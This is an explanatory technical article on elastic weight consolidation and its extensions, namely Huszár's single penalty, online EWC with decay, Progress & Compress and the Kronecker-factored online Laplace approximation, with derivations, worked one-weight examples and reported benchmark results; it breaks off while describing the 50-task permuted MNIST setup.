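# Online EWC, Progress &amp; Compress and the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation: extensions of elastic weight consolidation

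## Elastic weight consolidation with more than two tasks, 2017 to early 2018

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training one neural network on several tasks in turn without it forgetting the earlier ones. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps to reduce a loss, the measure of error on the current task. If a network learns task A and then trains only on task B, the loss doesn't measure error on A, so training changes the weights that A depends on and performance on A collapses. Researchers have studied this collapse, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989.

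Training on all the tasks at once avoids the problem, but it requires keeping the old data, and the store grows with every task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016; published in PNAS in 2017) introduced EWC, which does not require keeping that data. Most of the researchers were at the London company DeepMind. They reasoned that because a large network has many settings of its weights that solve a task equally well, some solution to task B probably lies close to the solution already found for task A. EWC steers training towards such a solution by adding a penalty to the loss for moving weights away from their old values. DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* compares the penalty to a spring on each connection, stiffer where the connection mattered more to the old task.

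### The penalty for two tasks

The stiffness of each spring comes from probability theory. Write θ for the parameters and θᴬ for their values at the end of training on task A (the superscript names a task and is not a power). Instead of asking for the one best θ, ask how probable each θ is given the data. Bayes' rule, applied to the data of A and then of B, gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A)

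The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, which needs only B's data. The last term does not depend on θ, so training can ignore it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote it as log p(B), a harmless error that Ferenc Huszár corrected in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017). All the information about task A is in the middle term, the posterior distribution p(θ | A), which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network.

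EWC replaces it with a Laplace approximation: a Gaussian centred on the peak of the distribution, with the curvature at the peak as its precision, the inverse of its covariance. The reasoning is a Taylor expansion. At θᴬ the slope of −log p(θ | A) is zero, because training on A ended at a minimum, so the first term that matters is the quadratic one:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θᴬ)ᵀ H (θ − θᴬ) + constant

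H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Computing it takes a lot of computation, so EWC uses the Fisher information instead, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on its parameters. For a single weight i, the Fisher value Fᵢ is the average of the squared derivative of the log-probability of the output with respect to that weight. Fᵢ is near zero if a small change to the weight hardly affects the predictions. Near a good minimum, the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian of the average loss. It requires only first derivatives and never has negative curvature. As Huszár points out, the substitution assumes that the network predicts task A almost perfectly. The original paper doesn't explain how to compute the average, and implementations differ. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) addresses this problem.

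Even the Fisher matrix is too large to store. A network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries, so EWC makes a diagonal approximation: it keeps one importance value per weight and sets every entry that links two weights to zero. The loss for task B then becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)²

Here θᴬ is the anchor, the stored point from which the penalty measures distance. A strict derivation would set λ, the penalty strength, to the number of training examples from task A. With finite data, though, a Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues left λ as a number to tune.

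They tested the method on permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digit images by its own fixed permutation. The tasks are therefore equally hard but need different solutions. Over three such tasks, a network trained with plain gradient descent forgot the earlier ones. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly. When the penalty on each weight was scaled by its Fisher value, the network learned the second task and retained the first. On longer sequences the error rate grew only modestly, whereas earlier attempts had given reasonable results on at most two permutations.

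The second, harder test used ten Atari games, with the agent returning to each of them several times. Human-level play on a game scored 1, for a maximum total of 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned to play several games, though they did not match ten separately trained networks. The agent also had a separate replay memory for each game and a few game-specific parameters, so EWC was not solely responsible for its performance.

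Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the Fisher values directly by training an agent on one game and adding random noise to its weights. Noise that spared the weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the values were useful for ranking the weights by importance. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did just as much damage as the noise that spared high-Fisher weights. They concluded that their estimate was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

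### From the third task on

For a third task the original paper has only a short instruction. The network should stay close to the learned parameters of both A and B, using either two penalties or one, since "the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty". The Atari section is more explicit: at each switch of task the method adds a penalty anchored at the current parameters. This is per-task EWC, and for task C its loss is

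L_C(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᴬᵢ (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᴮᵢ (θᵢ − θᴮᵢ)²

Other researchers read the paper the same way. For example, the benchmark *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* defines EWC as a sum over all previous steps, each with its own stored parameters and importance values.

In a note dated 12 December 2017 and a 2018 letter to PNAS, Huszár objected that this sum does not follow from the derivation. EWC is a Laplace approximation with a tunable strength for two tasks, but not for three.

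His argument applies the two-task recipe a second time. Before task C arrives, the network needs an approximation to p(θ | A, B). The data from A are gone, so the best available stand-in for −log p(θ | A, B) is the function that training on B has just minimised: B's loss plus the penalty around θᴬ. Expand that function around its own minimum, θᴮ. The slope there is zero, as before. The curvature has two parts. B's loss contributes approximately λFᴮ, and the penalty for A contributes λFᴬ, which is the same everywhere because the penalty is a quadratic. The result is one penalty:

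L_C(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ (Fᴬᵢ + Fᴮᵢ)(θᵢ − θᴮᵢ)²

The anchor θᴬ has dropped out. It is no longer needed because θᴮ is already a compromise, which training reached while the first penalty was pulling the parameters back towards θᴬ. Keeping a penalty at θᴬ as well as one at θᴮ would count the data from task A twice. Repeating the step for further tasks always gives a single penalty, anchored at the latest parameters, whose strength is the sum of all the Fisher values so far.

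A network with one weight, θ, shows the size of the effect. Tasks A, B and C have the losses ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)², with minima at 0, 1 and 2. Each loss has curvature 1, so the example uses 1 for every Fisher value, and it also sets λ to 1. Training on A ends at 0. Training on B with the penalty ½θ² then ends at 0.5, halfway between the minima of A and B.

Per-task EWC now has one penalty centred at 0 and another at 0.5. Their sum has curvature 2 and is centred at 0.25. The single penalty also has curvature 2, but it is centred at 0.5, where the combined loss of A and B has its minimum. Training on C then ends at (0 + 0.5 + 2)/3, or 0.83, under per-task EWC. Under the single penalty it ends at (0.5 + 0.5 + 2)/3, or 1, which matches joint training on all three tasks. The table adds a task D with its minimum at 3.

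| | Centre after A and B | Curvature after A and B | Solution after C | Solution after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task EWC | 0.25 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Single penalty | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Joint training | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The double counting therefore affects the centre of the penalty but not its stiffness, which is identical in the two schemes. In this example, task A keeps half of the total influence on the solution however many tasks follow, whereas joint training would give it a third after C and a quarter after D. At first, most of task A's extra influence is taken from task B, whose share after C is a sixth.

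In this example, the penalty for task A is correctly centred at 0, A's minimum, but the penalty for task B is centred at 0.5, although B's minimum is at 1. Huszár's second proposal keeps a separate penalty for each task but corrects the centres with a formula, which here moves B's to 1. He recommended this version for cases where old data may come back, because one can then drop that dataset's penalty and train on the data as if for the first time.

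Real networks don't have exactly quadratic losses, and the bias may be smaller than in this example. For one weight with curvature p from task A and q from task B, per-task EWC puts the centre too close to A's minimum by pq/(p + q)² times the distance between the two minima. That fraction is largest, at a quarter, when p equals q, so the worked example is the worst case for two tasks. It falls to zero when only one of the tasks depends on the weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much pairs of permuted MNIST tasks relied on the same weights. With heavily shuffled images, they found little overlap in the early layers and more towards the output, so permuted MNIST may be a mild test of double counting.

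Tuning can also hide the bias, as Huszár conceded. If a later task's penalty has a higher λ than an earlier task's, the two errors can offset each other. In the example, halving the stiffness of A's spring when C arrives moves the per-task solution from 0.83 to exactly 1, so an experimenter who chose the strengths by search would not notice the bias.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues answered Huszár in a letter whose title claims that their penalty "is empirically valid". The results of the original paper partly support this, because per-task EWC worked on sequences well beyond two tasks. But the team compared it with plain gradient descent, dropout and a uniform penalty, never with a single penalty at the latest anchor, and had chosen λ by hyperparameter search. The experiments therefore show that per-task EWC is useful, but not that its extra anchors do no harm. In 2018, a reviewer for the machine-learning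 conference NeurIPS who was assessing a rival Laplace method cited the reply but called the comparison between the two approaches "still in debate".

### Four separate weaknesses

The dispute was about where to place the anchor, but EWC as published also had other problems, and fixing one does not necessarily help with the others.

Storage is the easiest problem to fix. Per-task EWC, implemented literally, keeps an anchor and a Fisher value for every weight and every task, so ten tasks require twenty stored numbers per weight in addition to the weight itself. Huszár's single penalty needs only two, however many tasks there are. The original penalties can also be reduced to two numbers per weight, a centre and a stiffness, because a sum of quadratics is itself a quadratic. Merging them would save memory but leave the centre as biased as before.

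The biased centre needs Huszár's change of anchor, or his corrected centres if the penalties are to stay separate.

Neither change affects the total stiffness, which rises with every task in both schemes. In the one-weight example, the single penalty has curvature 10 after ten tasks, so an eleventh task can move the weight only one eleventh of the way from the anchor to that task's minimum. This is correct for an exact Bayesian learner, because all eleven tasks should count equally. But a network of fixed size trained on a long sequence of tasks gradually loses the ability to learn new ones. Online EWC, published in May 2018, added a decay factor to let old importance values fade.

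Finally, the diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, with the loss ½(θ₁ + θ₂)² and a minimum at zero. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, but the diagonal penalty is 1. Raising both by 1 increases the loss by 2, but the penalty is still 1. Changing λ scales both penalties equally, so it cannot correct both errors. Correcting them requires a richer description of the curvature, which Ritter, Botev and Barber built from Kronecker factors in the same month.

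## Online EWC and Progress &amp; Compress, May 2018

Huszár proposed the single penalty without testing it on a neural network. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) ran some of the missing experiments in *Progress &amp; Compress*. They added a factor that makes old penalties fade and called the result online EWC. They built it into a larger system with two networks, one for learning the current task and one for storing what was learned from earlier tasks.

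### A penalty that fades

When task i arrives, online EWC has two stored numbers for each weight. One is the weight's value at the end of the previous task, and together these values form the anchor θ∗ᵢ₋₁. The other is its entry in the running Fisher, F∗ᵢ₋₁, the accumulated Fisher information of all tasks so far. The loss for task i is

Lᵢ(θ) + ½ ‖θ − θ∗ᵢ₋₁‖², weighted by γF∗ᵢ₋₁

The weighting multiplies each weight's squared distance from the anchor by that weight's entry in γF∗ᵢ₋₁. In practice the penalty strength λ multiplies the whole penalty, as in the original method. After training, the new parameters replace the old anchor, and the running Fisher becomes

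F∗ᵢ = γF∗ᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is the Fisher information of the task just learned. The decay factor γ is a number of at most 1. At γ = 1 this is Huszár's penalty.

The storage is the same for every γ, but the stiffness is not. Suppose that a weight is equally important to every task and that each task adds one unit to its running Fisher. After n tasks the total is n units at γ = 1 and (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) units otherwise. For 50 tasks this gives:

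| γ | Stiffness after 50 tasks | Limit for an endless sequence | What the first task keeps of its unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | none | 100% |
| 0.99 | 39.5 | 100 | 61% |
| 0.95 | 18.5 | 20 | 8% |

The single penalty solves the storage problem, but the stiffness still rises without limit unless γ is below 1. In the one-weight example with γ = 1, the 51st task can move the weight only 1/51 of the way to that task's minimum. With γ below 1, that fraction never falls below 1 − γ, which is 5% at γ = 0.95. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same decline for EWC without decay in a fixed-size network, where the summed Fisher grows in proportion to the number of tasks and the share of new information the network can store falls as a power law.

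A drawback of online EWC is that it forgets old tasks by design. In the one-weight example, it settles on a weighted average of the tasks' minima, and the influence of each task shrinks by a factor γ whenever another arrives. After 50 tasks at γ = 0.95, the first task has about 0.4% of the total influence, compared with 2% under joint training. Schwarz and colleagues considered this reasonable because a network with fixed capacity has to lose some old knowledge to learn new tasks, and gradual forgetting is better than catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting also helps when training on an old task stopped too early and its penalty protects a poor solution. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of reinforcement-learning agents, reports that online EWC kept adapting over a sequence of 100 tasks, whereas the accumulated constraints of per-task EWC slowed learning.

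The running Fisher contains another approximation, which decay does not remove. Each task's Fisher values are computed for the network as it was when that task ended. A strict derivation would require recomputing them at every new anchor, which Schwarz and colleagues call infeasible.

### Where the decay factor comes from

The factor's original purpose was to handle tasks that come back. If a task returns and the method adds its Fisher values again, the penalty counts the same data twice. Huszár's version avoids this by keeping separate, corrected penalties, but its storage grows with the number of tasks. His version is a form of expectation propagation, which approximates a posterior distribution by a product of simple functions, one for each dataset.

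In *Stochastic Expectation Propagation*, Li, Hernández-Lobato and Turner (2015) had already introduced a method that stores only the overall approximation, treating it as the prior times N copies of one average factor. To update on a piece of data, the method removes one copy, adds the data and refits. On their test problems, it worked almost as well as full expectation propagation and reduced memory use by a factor of N.

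If the approximation is a Gaussian and the prior is flat, removing one of N copies leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the precision by 1 − 1/N. Online EWC also keeps the mean but multiplies the precision by γ. Setting γ to 1 − 1/N makes sense for a repeating set of N tasks, because the running Fisher then settles at N units, one for each task. Without decay, five passes through 50 equally important tasks would build up 250 units.

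Schwarz and colleagues did not compute γ this way but tuned it. For the 50 recurring tasks in their main experiment, the formula gives 0.98. They searched over a set of values that had none between 0.95 and 0.99, and selected 0.95 for online EWC on its own and 0.99 inside Progress & Compress.

When a task is new to the network, there is no earlier copy to remove. A γ below 1 then discards information that an exact Bayesian learner would keep, and the only reason to use it is limited capacity. The method applies the same decay whether the task is new or repeated, so it requires detecting that the task has changed but not identifying which task has arrived. A shift in simple statistics, such as the rewards an agent receives, is often enough to detect the change.

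### Putting tasks on the same scale

Adding up Fisher values only makes sense if they are comparable between tasks, and in reinforcement learning they often aren't. When an agent's policy is nearly deterministic, a small change to the weights alters its action probabilities more, so the Fisher values are larger. EWC would therefore protect that task more strongly even if it was no more important than the others.

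Decay only slowly corrects differences in scale between tasks' Fisher values. At γ = 0.95, a task whose Fisher values are 100 times larger than the other tasks' will count more than a new task until about 90 further tasks have been learned. Schwarz and colleagues instead normalise each task's Fisher before adding it, so that only the relative importance of the weights within a task matters.

Later implementations scale the Fisher differently. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) normalizes the vector of a task's Fisher values by its length. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) divides the running Fisher by its largest entry after every task. This caps the stiffness whatever the value of γ, so γ is no longer needed to limit it.

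Implementations also differ in whether they apply γ in the penalty as well as in the update. The original equations and the robust-control paper include it in both. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which studies emotion recognition from brain signals, sets γ to 0.9 and uses it only in the update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, also leave it out of the penalty, arguing that a second γ would reduce old contributions twice.

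The disagreement makes little practical difference unless γ is close to zero. In the original equations, the extra γ does not build up over time, because the update starts from the stored F∗ᵢ₋₁ and not from the reduced value in the penalty. It multiplies the whole penalty by γ, so a slightly different λ would have the same effect. At γ = 0.95, the two versions differ by 5% in penalty strength. At γ = 0, the original loss has no penalty, while the other version still protects the most recent task.

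The question makes no difference for Zhang and colleagues, because they set γ to 1. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another, then tested its recall of all of them. They updated only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's own weights, and rescaled each task's Fisher to the average size of the first task's.

| | Random symbol pairs | Invented facts | Real facts |
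|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after 100 tasks, plain fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Recall after 100 tasks, online EWC | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Recall right after each task, plain fine-tuning | 97.4% | 96.0% | 97.9% |
| Recall right after each task, online EWC | 86.0% | 89.2% | 99.0% |

Online EWC retained very little and, on two of the three datasets, made new material harder to learn. On the symbol pairs, learning collapsed in some runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to merging each task's adapter into the model and starting a new one, after which the stored Fisher values apply to freshly initialised weights with a different role. If they are right, the result mostly reflects a problem with combining online EWC and adapter merging. The experiment also does not test decay, since at γ = 1 the stiffness rises through all 100 tasks. They used only one value of λ.

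No method did well alone in their study. The best single method retained 8.1% on average over the three datasets, against 1.2% for plain fine-tuning. The best combination reached 34.9%. It used merged adapters, practice on examples generated by the previous model, training to match that model's outputs, and Synaptic Intelligence, a penalty similar to online EWC that measures importance during training.

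### Two networks instead of one

Even with decay, EWC in a single network penalizes changes to the same weights that must learn the new task. Progress & Compress therefore uses two networks with the same layout, which take turns. The active column learns the current task, and the knowledge base stores all earlier skills.

In the progress phase, the knowledge base stays fixed and the active column trains with no penalty. It can still use what the knowledge base has learned, through connections between corresponding layers. Schwarz and colleagues took this idea from Progressive Networks, an earlier design that adds a complete new column for every task and therefore grows quadratically. Layer i of the active column computes

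hᵢ = σ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ ⊙ Uᵢσ(Vᵢhᵢ₋₁ᴷᴮ + cᵢ) + bᵢ)

Here σ is the usual nonlinearity, and Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ is an ordinary layer. The middle term takes the knowledge base's activations from the layer below, hᵢ₋₁ᴷᴮ, and passes them through a small separate network. The vector αᵢ then scales the result unit by unit. Its entries start between 0 and 0.1, so the connection is weak at first, and training strengthens it where it helps.

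In the compress phase, the active column stays fixed and the knowledge base learns to imitate it, a procedure called distillation. If πₖ is the active column's output after learning task k and πᴷᴮ is the knowledge base's output, the loss is

E[KL(πₖ(·|x) ‖ πᴷᴮ(·|x))] + ½ ‖θᴷᴮ − θᴷᴮₖ₋₁‖², weighted by γF∗ₖ₋₁

The first term measures how far the two networks' predicted probabilities differ, averaged over inputs x from the current task. The second is the online EWC penalty on the knowledge base. Neither term requires data from earlier tasks. In reinforcement learning, it also helps that the size of the imitation loss doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, which can vary greatly between games.

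The active column can then restart from random weights for the next task or keep its current weights. Schwarz and colleagues recommend restarting when the tasks are diverse. However, the knowledge base must still fit every task into a fixed number of weights under the same kind of penalty as before, so the system still has the limits of online EWC.

### Fifty alphabets

The largest test used Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as a task. The networks trained on the whole sequence of tasks up to five times. The table gives the average test accuracy (%) over all 50 alphabets, with the standard deviation over five random task orders.

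| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 88.3 | – | 5,680K |
| Progressive Networks | 86.5 ± 0.9 | – | 108,000K |
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.2 ± 4.6 | 60.7 ± 3.8 | 217K |
| Per-task EWC | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 76.0 ± 3.2 | 11,100K |
| Online EWC | 70.0 ± 3.2 | 79.2 ± 1.9 | 446K |
| Progress &amp; Compress | 70.3 ± 3.3 | 82.8 ± 1.4 | 659K |

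After one pass, per-task EWC, online EWC and Progress &amp; Compress are too close to rank, given how much their scores varied between task orders. After five passes, online EWC is 3.2 points ahead of per-task EWC, and Progress &amp; Compress is 3.7 points ahead of online EWC. The 3.7-point gap is more convincing because the scores of those two methods varied less. All settings were tuned for the best score after five passes, so the one-pass column doesn't show how well any method could do if tuned for a single pass.

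Online EWC's gain in accuracy is small compared with its memory saving, which is a factor of 25 over per-task EWC. That factor is probably an underestimate, because the count for per-task EWC, about 51 times the size of the network alone, allows for only one stored number per weight per task. A literal implementation stores two and would need nearly twice as much memory. Merging the original penalties would have saved about as much memory as online EWC did.

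The experiment also cannot show which change to EWC produced the gain. The search for γ ran from 0.7 to 0.99, so online EWC always had both the single anchor and some decay. The search did not include γ = 1, which would have tested Huszár's penalty alone.

### When the old anchors help

On Omniglot, Schwarz and colleagues compared online EWC with per-task EWC, using the same λ for both, and tracked accuracy on the first alphabet while the network learned the other 49. They found no significant difference. They had expected per-task EWC to forget the first alphabet less, because it keeps pulling the network towards its solution for that task, while online EWC has only a single anchor.

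van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, got a similar result on split MNIST, in which a network learns to tell apart five pairs of digits, one pair after another. When the network knew which pair it was being tested on, per-task EWC scored 98.6% and online EWC 99.1%. Without that information they scored 64.0% and 64.3%, not far above the 59.2% of a network with no protection. Five tasks are too few for rising stiffness to matter much, so the test mainly compares the anchors.

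In their appendix, Schwarz and colleagues report one experiment in which per-task EWC did better than online EWC. They trained a very small network on five permuted MNIST tasks without tuning the settings, to imitate problems that are hard for the network, and varied the number of training steps per task. With 500 or 1,000 steps, per-task EWC was more accurate than online EWC on all five tasks. With 10,000 steps, per-task EWC had more trouble retaining the latest tasks. Online EWC retained the older ones poorly, though still better than training with no penalty.

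The result for short training fits Huszár's derivation, which assumes that training on each task reaches a minimum. If training stops well before a minimum, the latest parameters summarize earlier tasks less well, and the old anchor still holds useful information. The single penalty is therefore safest when the network trains to convergence on every task, as it did on Omniglot.

### Atari games and mazes

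The Omniglot scores reflect both how well a network learns new tasks and how well it remembers old ones. To isolate the learning of new tasks, Schwarz and colleagues trained agents on up to five Atari games, then measured their score on a new game as a percentage of the score of a network trained only on that game.

| Earlier games | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress &amp; Compress, active column restarted | 127 | 129 | 125 | 129 | 128 |
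| Progress &amp; Compress, active column continued | 131 | 127 | 114 | 106 | 101 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 117 | 125 | 117 | 105 | 98 |
| Per-task EWC | 55 | 53 | 53 | 50 | 54 |
| Online EWC | 53 | 53 | 49 | 50 | 57 |

Both versions of EWC reached only about half the normal score, so decay did not help. The full drop appeared after a single earlier game, when there was only one penalty, and it grew no worse over the next four. Schwarz and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that accumulating Fisher penalties over-constrain a network, but a penalty that is too stiff from the start, or a poor starting point for the new game, would explain the scores better.

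The restarted active column did better than a network trained from scratch regardless of how many games came before, which suggests that the connections to the knowledge base are useful. These scores were measured on the active column before the knowledge base had absorbed the new game, so they show how well the system learns. A separate experiment tested how much it retains by having agents play six games in rotation, visiting each game five times for 50 million frames per visit. Judged by its knowledge base alone, Progress & Compress did clearly better than the alternatives on several games and about as well or slightly worse on the rest. A lower γ could raise the overall score, because an agent that returns to a game can relearn what it has lost.

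EWC's difficulty with new tasks also depends on how much they differ from earlier ones. In a third set of experiments, agents learned to navigate seven similar 3D mazes and then an eighth. Online EWC benefited from its earlier training, though less than Progress &amp; Compress, which matched plain fine-tuning.

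## The Kronecker-factored online Laplace approximation, May 2018

Online EWC still has only one importance value per weight, so it ignores interactions between weights just as the original method did. Weights that feed the same unit interact whenever their inputs are correlated. Take a unit with two inputs, a₁ and a₂, that resemble neighbouring pixels in an image: the average square of each is 1, and the average of their product is 0.9. Assume that the loss has curvature 1 with respect to the unit's output. Changing the two weights by δ₁ and δ₂ then changes the output by δ₁a₁ + δ₂a₂ and, near a minimum, raises the average loss by

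½(δ₁² + δ₂² + 1.8δ₁δ₂)

The loss rises by 0.1 for the change (1, −1), because the two effects mostly cancel, and by 1.9 for (1, 1), because they add up. A diagonal penalty leaves out the last term, so it equals 1 for both changes. Setting λ to 1.9 would make the penalty correct for (1, 1) but 19 times too high for (1, −1).

The mismatch grows with the number of inputs. If a unit has 100 inputs and every pair has an average product of 0.9, the true curvature is 90.1 in the direction that moves all the weights together and 0.1 in the other 99. The diagonal approximation has curvature 1 in all 100 directions. A diagonal penalty strong enough to protect the one important direction would therefore also block the other 99, which the network could use for new tasks.

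In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018), Ritter, Botev and Barber of University College London replaced EWC's diagonal matrix with a compact one that includes the interactions between weights within each layer.

### One Gaussian, refitted after every task

The online Laplace approximation summarizes the first t tasks as a Gaussian with mean μₜ and precision Λₜ. It alternates between two steps from Bayesian online learning, a 1998 framework by Manfred Opper and Ole Winther.

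The update step uses the Gaussian as the prior for the next task. If Dₜ₊₁ is that task's data, the training loss is

−log p(Dₜ₊₁ | θ) + ½(θ − μₜ)ᵀ Λₜ (θ − μₜ)

The resulting posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the projection step replaces it with a new Gaussian. Opper and Winther suggested the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior, but no formula gives it for a neural network. Ritter and colleagues use a Laplace approximation instead. The new mean μₜ₊₁ is the minimum that training has reached, and the new precision is the curvature there:

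Λₜ₊₁ = Hₜ₊₁(μₜ₊₁) + Λₜ

Hₜ₊₁ is the Hessian of the new task's loss. The first Λ is the precision of the prior over the weights, which has the same effect as ordinary weight decay.

The method uses Huszár's single penalty with a richer matrix. It has no decay factor, so the stiffness rises with every task. Ritter and colleagues consider this desirable because a posterior should become narrower as data accumulate. They expected the network to keep enough freedom for new tasks because the Hessians of neural networks are flat in most directions. But the network keeps that freedom only if the approximation preserves the flat directions. In the example with 100 inputs, the diagonal approximation makes each of them ten times too stiff.

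They also changed the position of the penalty strength λ. Multiplying the whole penalty by λ would change the training loss, and the next precision would then inherit the factor. The first task's Hessian would be multiplied by λ again at every step. They multiply only the new Hessian:

Λₜ₊₁ = λHₜ₊₁(μₜ₊₁) + Λₜ

A task now counts once while the network is learning it and λ times in every later penalty.

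If the Gaussian were accurate, the best λ would be 1. In the earlier one-weight example, where the curvature is exact, λ = 1 gives a weight of 1 after task C, the same as joint training, while λ = 3 gives 0.5, which is too close to the older tasks. Ritter and colleagues use the tuned value to check the approximation. A best λ well above 1 suggests that the Gaussian is too wide, and a value well below 1 suggests that it is too narrow.

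### One layer's curvature as a product

The full Hessian is too large to compute, so the method first drops all interactions between layers. Even a single layer's matrix is often too large, but it has a structure that *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) had used to speed up training.

A fully connected layer multiplies its inputs a by a weight matrix W to produce h = Wa, and then applies a nonlinearity. The weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. It affects the loss E only through hᵢ, so for a single training example

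∂E/∂Wᵢⱼ = aⱼ ∂E/∂hᵢ

Differentiating again with respect to another weight in the same layer gives

∂²E/∂Wᵢⱼ∂Wₖₗ = aⱼaₗGᵢₖ, where Gᵢₖ = ∂²E/∂hᵢ∂hₖ

Each entry of a layer's Hessian is the product of a term for the inputs and a term for the outputs. If Q is the matrix of input products aaᵀ and G is the matrix of output terms, the Hessian is the Kronecker product Q ⊗ G, which replaces every entry of Q with a copy of G multiplied by that entry. With one output of curvature 1, as in the opening example, the Hessian is Q. A single backward pass through the network, similar to the one that computes gradients, gives G for every layer. In their experiments, Ritter and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information, which EWC also uses and which factorizes in the same way.

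The factorization is exact for one example but not for a dataset, because an average of Kronecker products is not in general a Kronecker product. The standard solution is to average the two factors separately:

average of (Q ⊗ G) ≈ (average of Q) ⊗ (average of G)

This approximation would be exact if the input products were independent of the output curvature. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, used the same step and called it "a major approximation" that probably never becomes exact under realistic assumptions. They showed that the error disappears if the inputs and output gradients are jointly Gaussian. In a small network trained on MNIST, the approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the true Fisher matrix.

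A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose a task has two training examples, the first with inputs (1, 0) and output curvature 1, and the second with inputs (0, 1) and output curvature 0. The true average curvature is 0.5 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Averaging the factors separately gives 0.25 for both, while a diagonal approximation gets both values right. The Kronecker version therefore captures interactions between weights but loses some accuracy on individual weights. Such cases occur in real networks because a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common type, has zero output curvature whenever it is inactive.

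### The cost of computing and storing it

To calculate the penalty, the method never needs to write out the large matrix. If ΔW is the layer's change from its anchor and vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector, then

(Q ⊗ G) vec(ΔW) = vec(G ΔW Q)

The penalty is half the sum of the products of matching entries in ΔW and G ΔW Q. The formula in the May preprint has a stray transpose, which the conference version corrects.

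The first layer of the MNIST network in Ritter and colleagues' experiments has 785 inputs, including a constant input for the bias, and 100 outputs. The input factor has 785² = 616,225 entries and the output factor has 100² = 10,000. The table compares the curvature storage for this layer, excluding the anchor.

| Curvature of the layer | Entries after 1 task | Entries after 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
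| Diagonal, summed over tasks | 78,500 | 78,500 |
| Kronecker factors, one pair per task | 626,225 | 31.3 million |
| Kronecker factors, summed into one pair | 626,225 | 626,225 |
| Full matrix, summed over tasks | 6.2 billion | 6.2 billion |

One pair of factors takes about eight times as much storage as the diagonal and about one ten-thousandth as much as the full matrix. Botev and colleagues estimate that the full matrix takes several terabytes for layers about 1,000 units wide.

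The second row of the table shows a problem with the recursion. Diagonal matrices add up to a diagonal matrix, but two Kronecker products do not usually add up to a Kronecker product. Adding the factors separately creates unwanted cross terms:

(A + C) ⊗ (B + D) = A ⊗ B + C ⊗ D + A ⊗ D + C ⊗ B

The single penalty therefore has one anchor, but storing its precision exactly still requires a pair of factors for every task. For 50 tasks, this layer needs about four times as many numbers as it would under per-task EWC, which stores 7.85 million, including a separate anchor for each task.

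Ritter and colleagues did not mention this in the May preprint. In the conference version that December, they explained that the factors do not simply add and that their implementation kept an approximate Hessian in memory for every task. They suggested adding the factors separately if storage must stay constant, and compared this to the independence assumption already made within each task, but reported no experiment with it. Taken literally, the suggestion also gives the wrong scale. For 50 identical tasks, the product of the summed factors is 2,500 times one task's curvature instead of 50 times. Dividing one of the summed factors by the number of tasks would correct this. Later work fitted a single product to the sum more carefully.

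The method also adds computing time. Ritter and colleagues estimate that calculating the factors takes about as much computation as one extra pass through a task's data, but the penalty needs two matrix products at every training step. For the layer in the table, these products take about 70 million multiplications per pair of factors, while a forward pass of a 250-image batch through the layer takes about 20 million. With separate factors for each task, the work also grows with the number of tasks.

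### Fifty permuted tasks on a small network

The main experiment used a sequence of 50 permuted MNIST tasks and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Ritter and colleagues chose a smaller network than earlier studies had used, so that the tasks would compete for capacity. They compared three schemes, each with a diagonal and a Kronecker-factored curvature:

- The per-task scheme adds a penalty at each task's own anchor. With a diagonal curvature, this is per-task EWC.
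- The online scheme has a single penalty at the latest anchor.
- The recomputed scheme is like the online one, but after every task it measures the curvature of all tasks again at the latest parameters. It needs the old data, so it served only as a reference.

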